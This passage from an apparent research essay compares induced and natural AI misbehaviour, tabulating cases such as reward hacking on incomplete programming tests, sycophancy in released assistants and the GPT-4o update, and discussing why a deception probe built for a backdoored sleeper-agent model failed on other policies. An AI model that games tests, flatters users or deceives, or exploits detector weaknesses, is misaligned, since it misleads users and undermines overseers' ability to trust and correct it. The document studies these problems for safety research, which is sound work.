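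| Programming task with two tests | Yes | No | Incomplete tests, yes; using two of 34, no | Yes, by using the other tests | Yes, for the two tests |
| Sycophancy in five released assistants | No | No | Yes | Only partly, since raters share the preference | Yes |
| Answers written on orders to deceive | No training took place | Yes | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Backdoored coding model | No flaw in the reward | Yes | No | Not applicable | Yes |
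| Crafted rewards that invite hacking | Yes | Partly, since the flaws guided the model towards it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated users | Yes | Expected, and directly rewarded | Of growing interest in 2024 | The fixes tried worked only partly | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | No | No | Yes, at a leading developer | Yes, but only after release | Yes, after release |
| Public reward models that favour agreement | No | Only in the test answers | Yes | Possibly, with a penalty for agreement | Yes |

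The reading task and the GPT-4o update both have "no" in the intended behaviour column, and Wen and colleagues rely on this comparison in their reply. The two cases differ in almost every other column.

A developer could fix the bias in public reward models by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size stops this agreement from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect it, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

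### What an induced result can still establish

An induced result can show that something is possible, even if the users are simulated. The experiment with 2% of users gave one clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the argument that good feedback from the other 98% would prevent harmful behaviour.

An experiment can reveal a mechanism because the experimenter can remove the suspected cause and train again. The GPT-4o incident is more realistic, but outsiders can't rerun it without the thumbs-up data. If an experiment and a real incident show the same pattern, the experiment makes the suspected cause of the incident more plausible.

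But an induced result can't show how often the behaviour occurs in practice. If an experimenter tries ten flawed judges and eight lead to misleading answers, the 80% depends on which judges the experimenter chose. Estimating a real frequency would require a representative sample of developers' training runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. A single natural case isn't enough either. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates, which is far too few to estimate a general rate from the withdrawal of one update.

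Researchers can also use induced misbehaviour to test detection methods, since they know which outputs are bad. But a method that passes such a test may fail on other models. Wen and colleagues found that a probe that worked on a backdoored model failed on their own policies. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built the original probe in 2024 for the model from *Sleeper Agents*, using only two short training examples. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's internal activations for one answer from those for the other gives a direction, and the probe scores new outputs by how far their activations lie along it.

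Wen and colleagues replaced this method with a small trained network for their own policies. They tried different layers, learning-rate schedules and ways of preventing overfitting, and reported the best score. This should have made the network look better than it was, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its failure.

Wen and colleagues conclude that natural and induced deception may be inherently different. Their result supports the warning that a detector can work on a backdoored model and fail elsewhere. It doesn't show that intention makes the difference, because the two cases also differ in other ways. Unlike Wen and colleagues' policies, which had no trigger, the backdoored model learned to switch behaviour when one appeared, so its activations may contain a clear signal of which behaviour is active.

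Those policies may also not have known that their answers were wrong. In the reading task, the policy usually lacked the part of the story needed to answer the question, and in the programming task it may not have known that its program would fail the remaining tests. A probe for knowing deception can't detect it in a policy that is only guessing. To separate these explanations, researchers could run the probe on policies that give a wrong answer to get a higher score from the judge but answer the same question correctly when asked neutrally. If the probe works on those policies, it probably failed on the original policies because they didn't know their answers were wrong. If it fails again, natural misbehaviour may be harder to detect even when the policy knows the truth.
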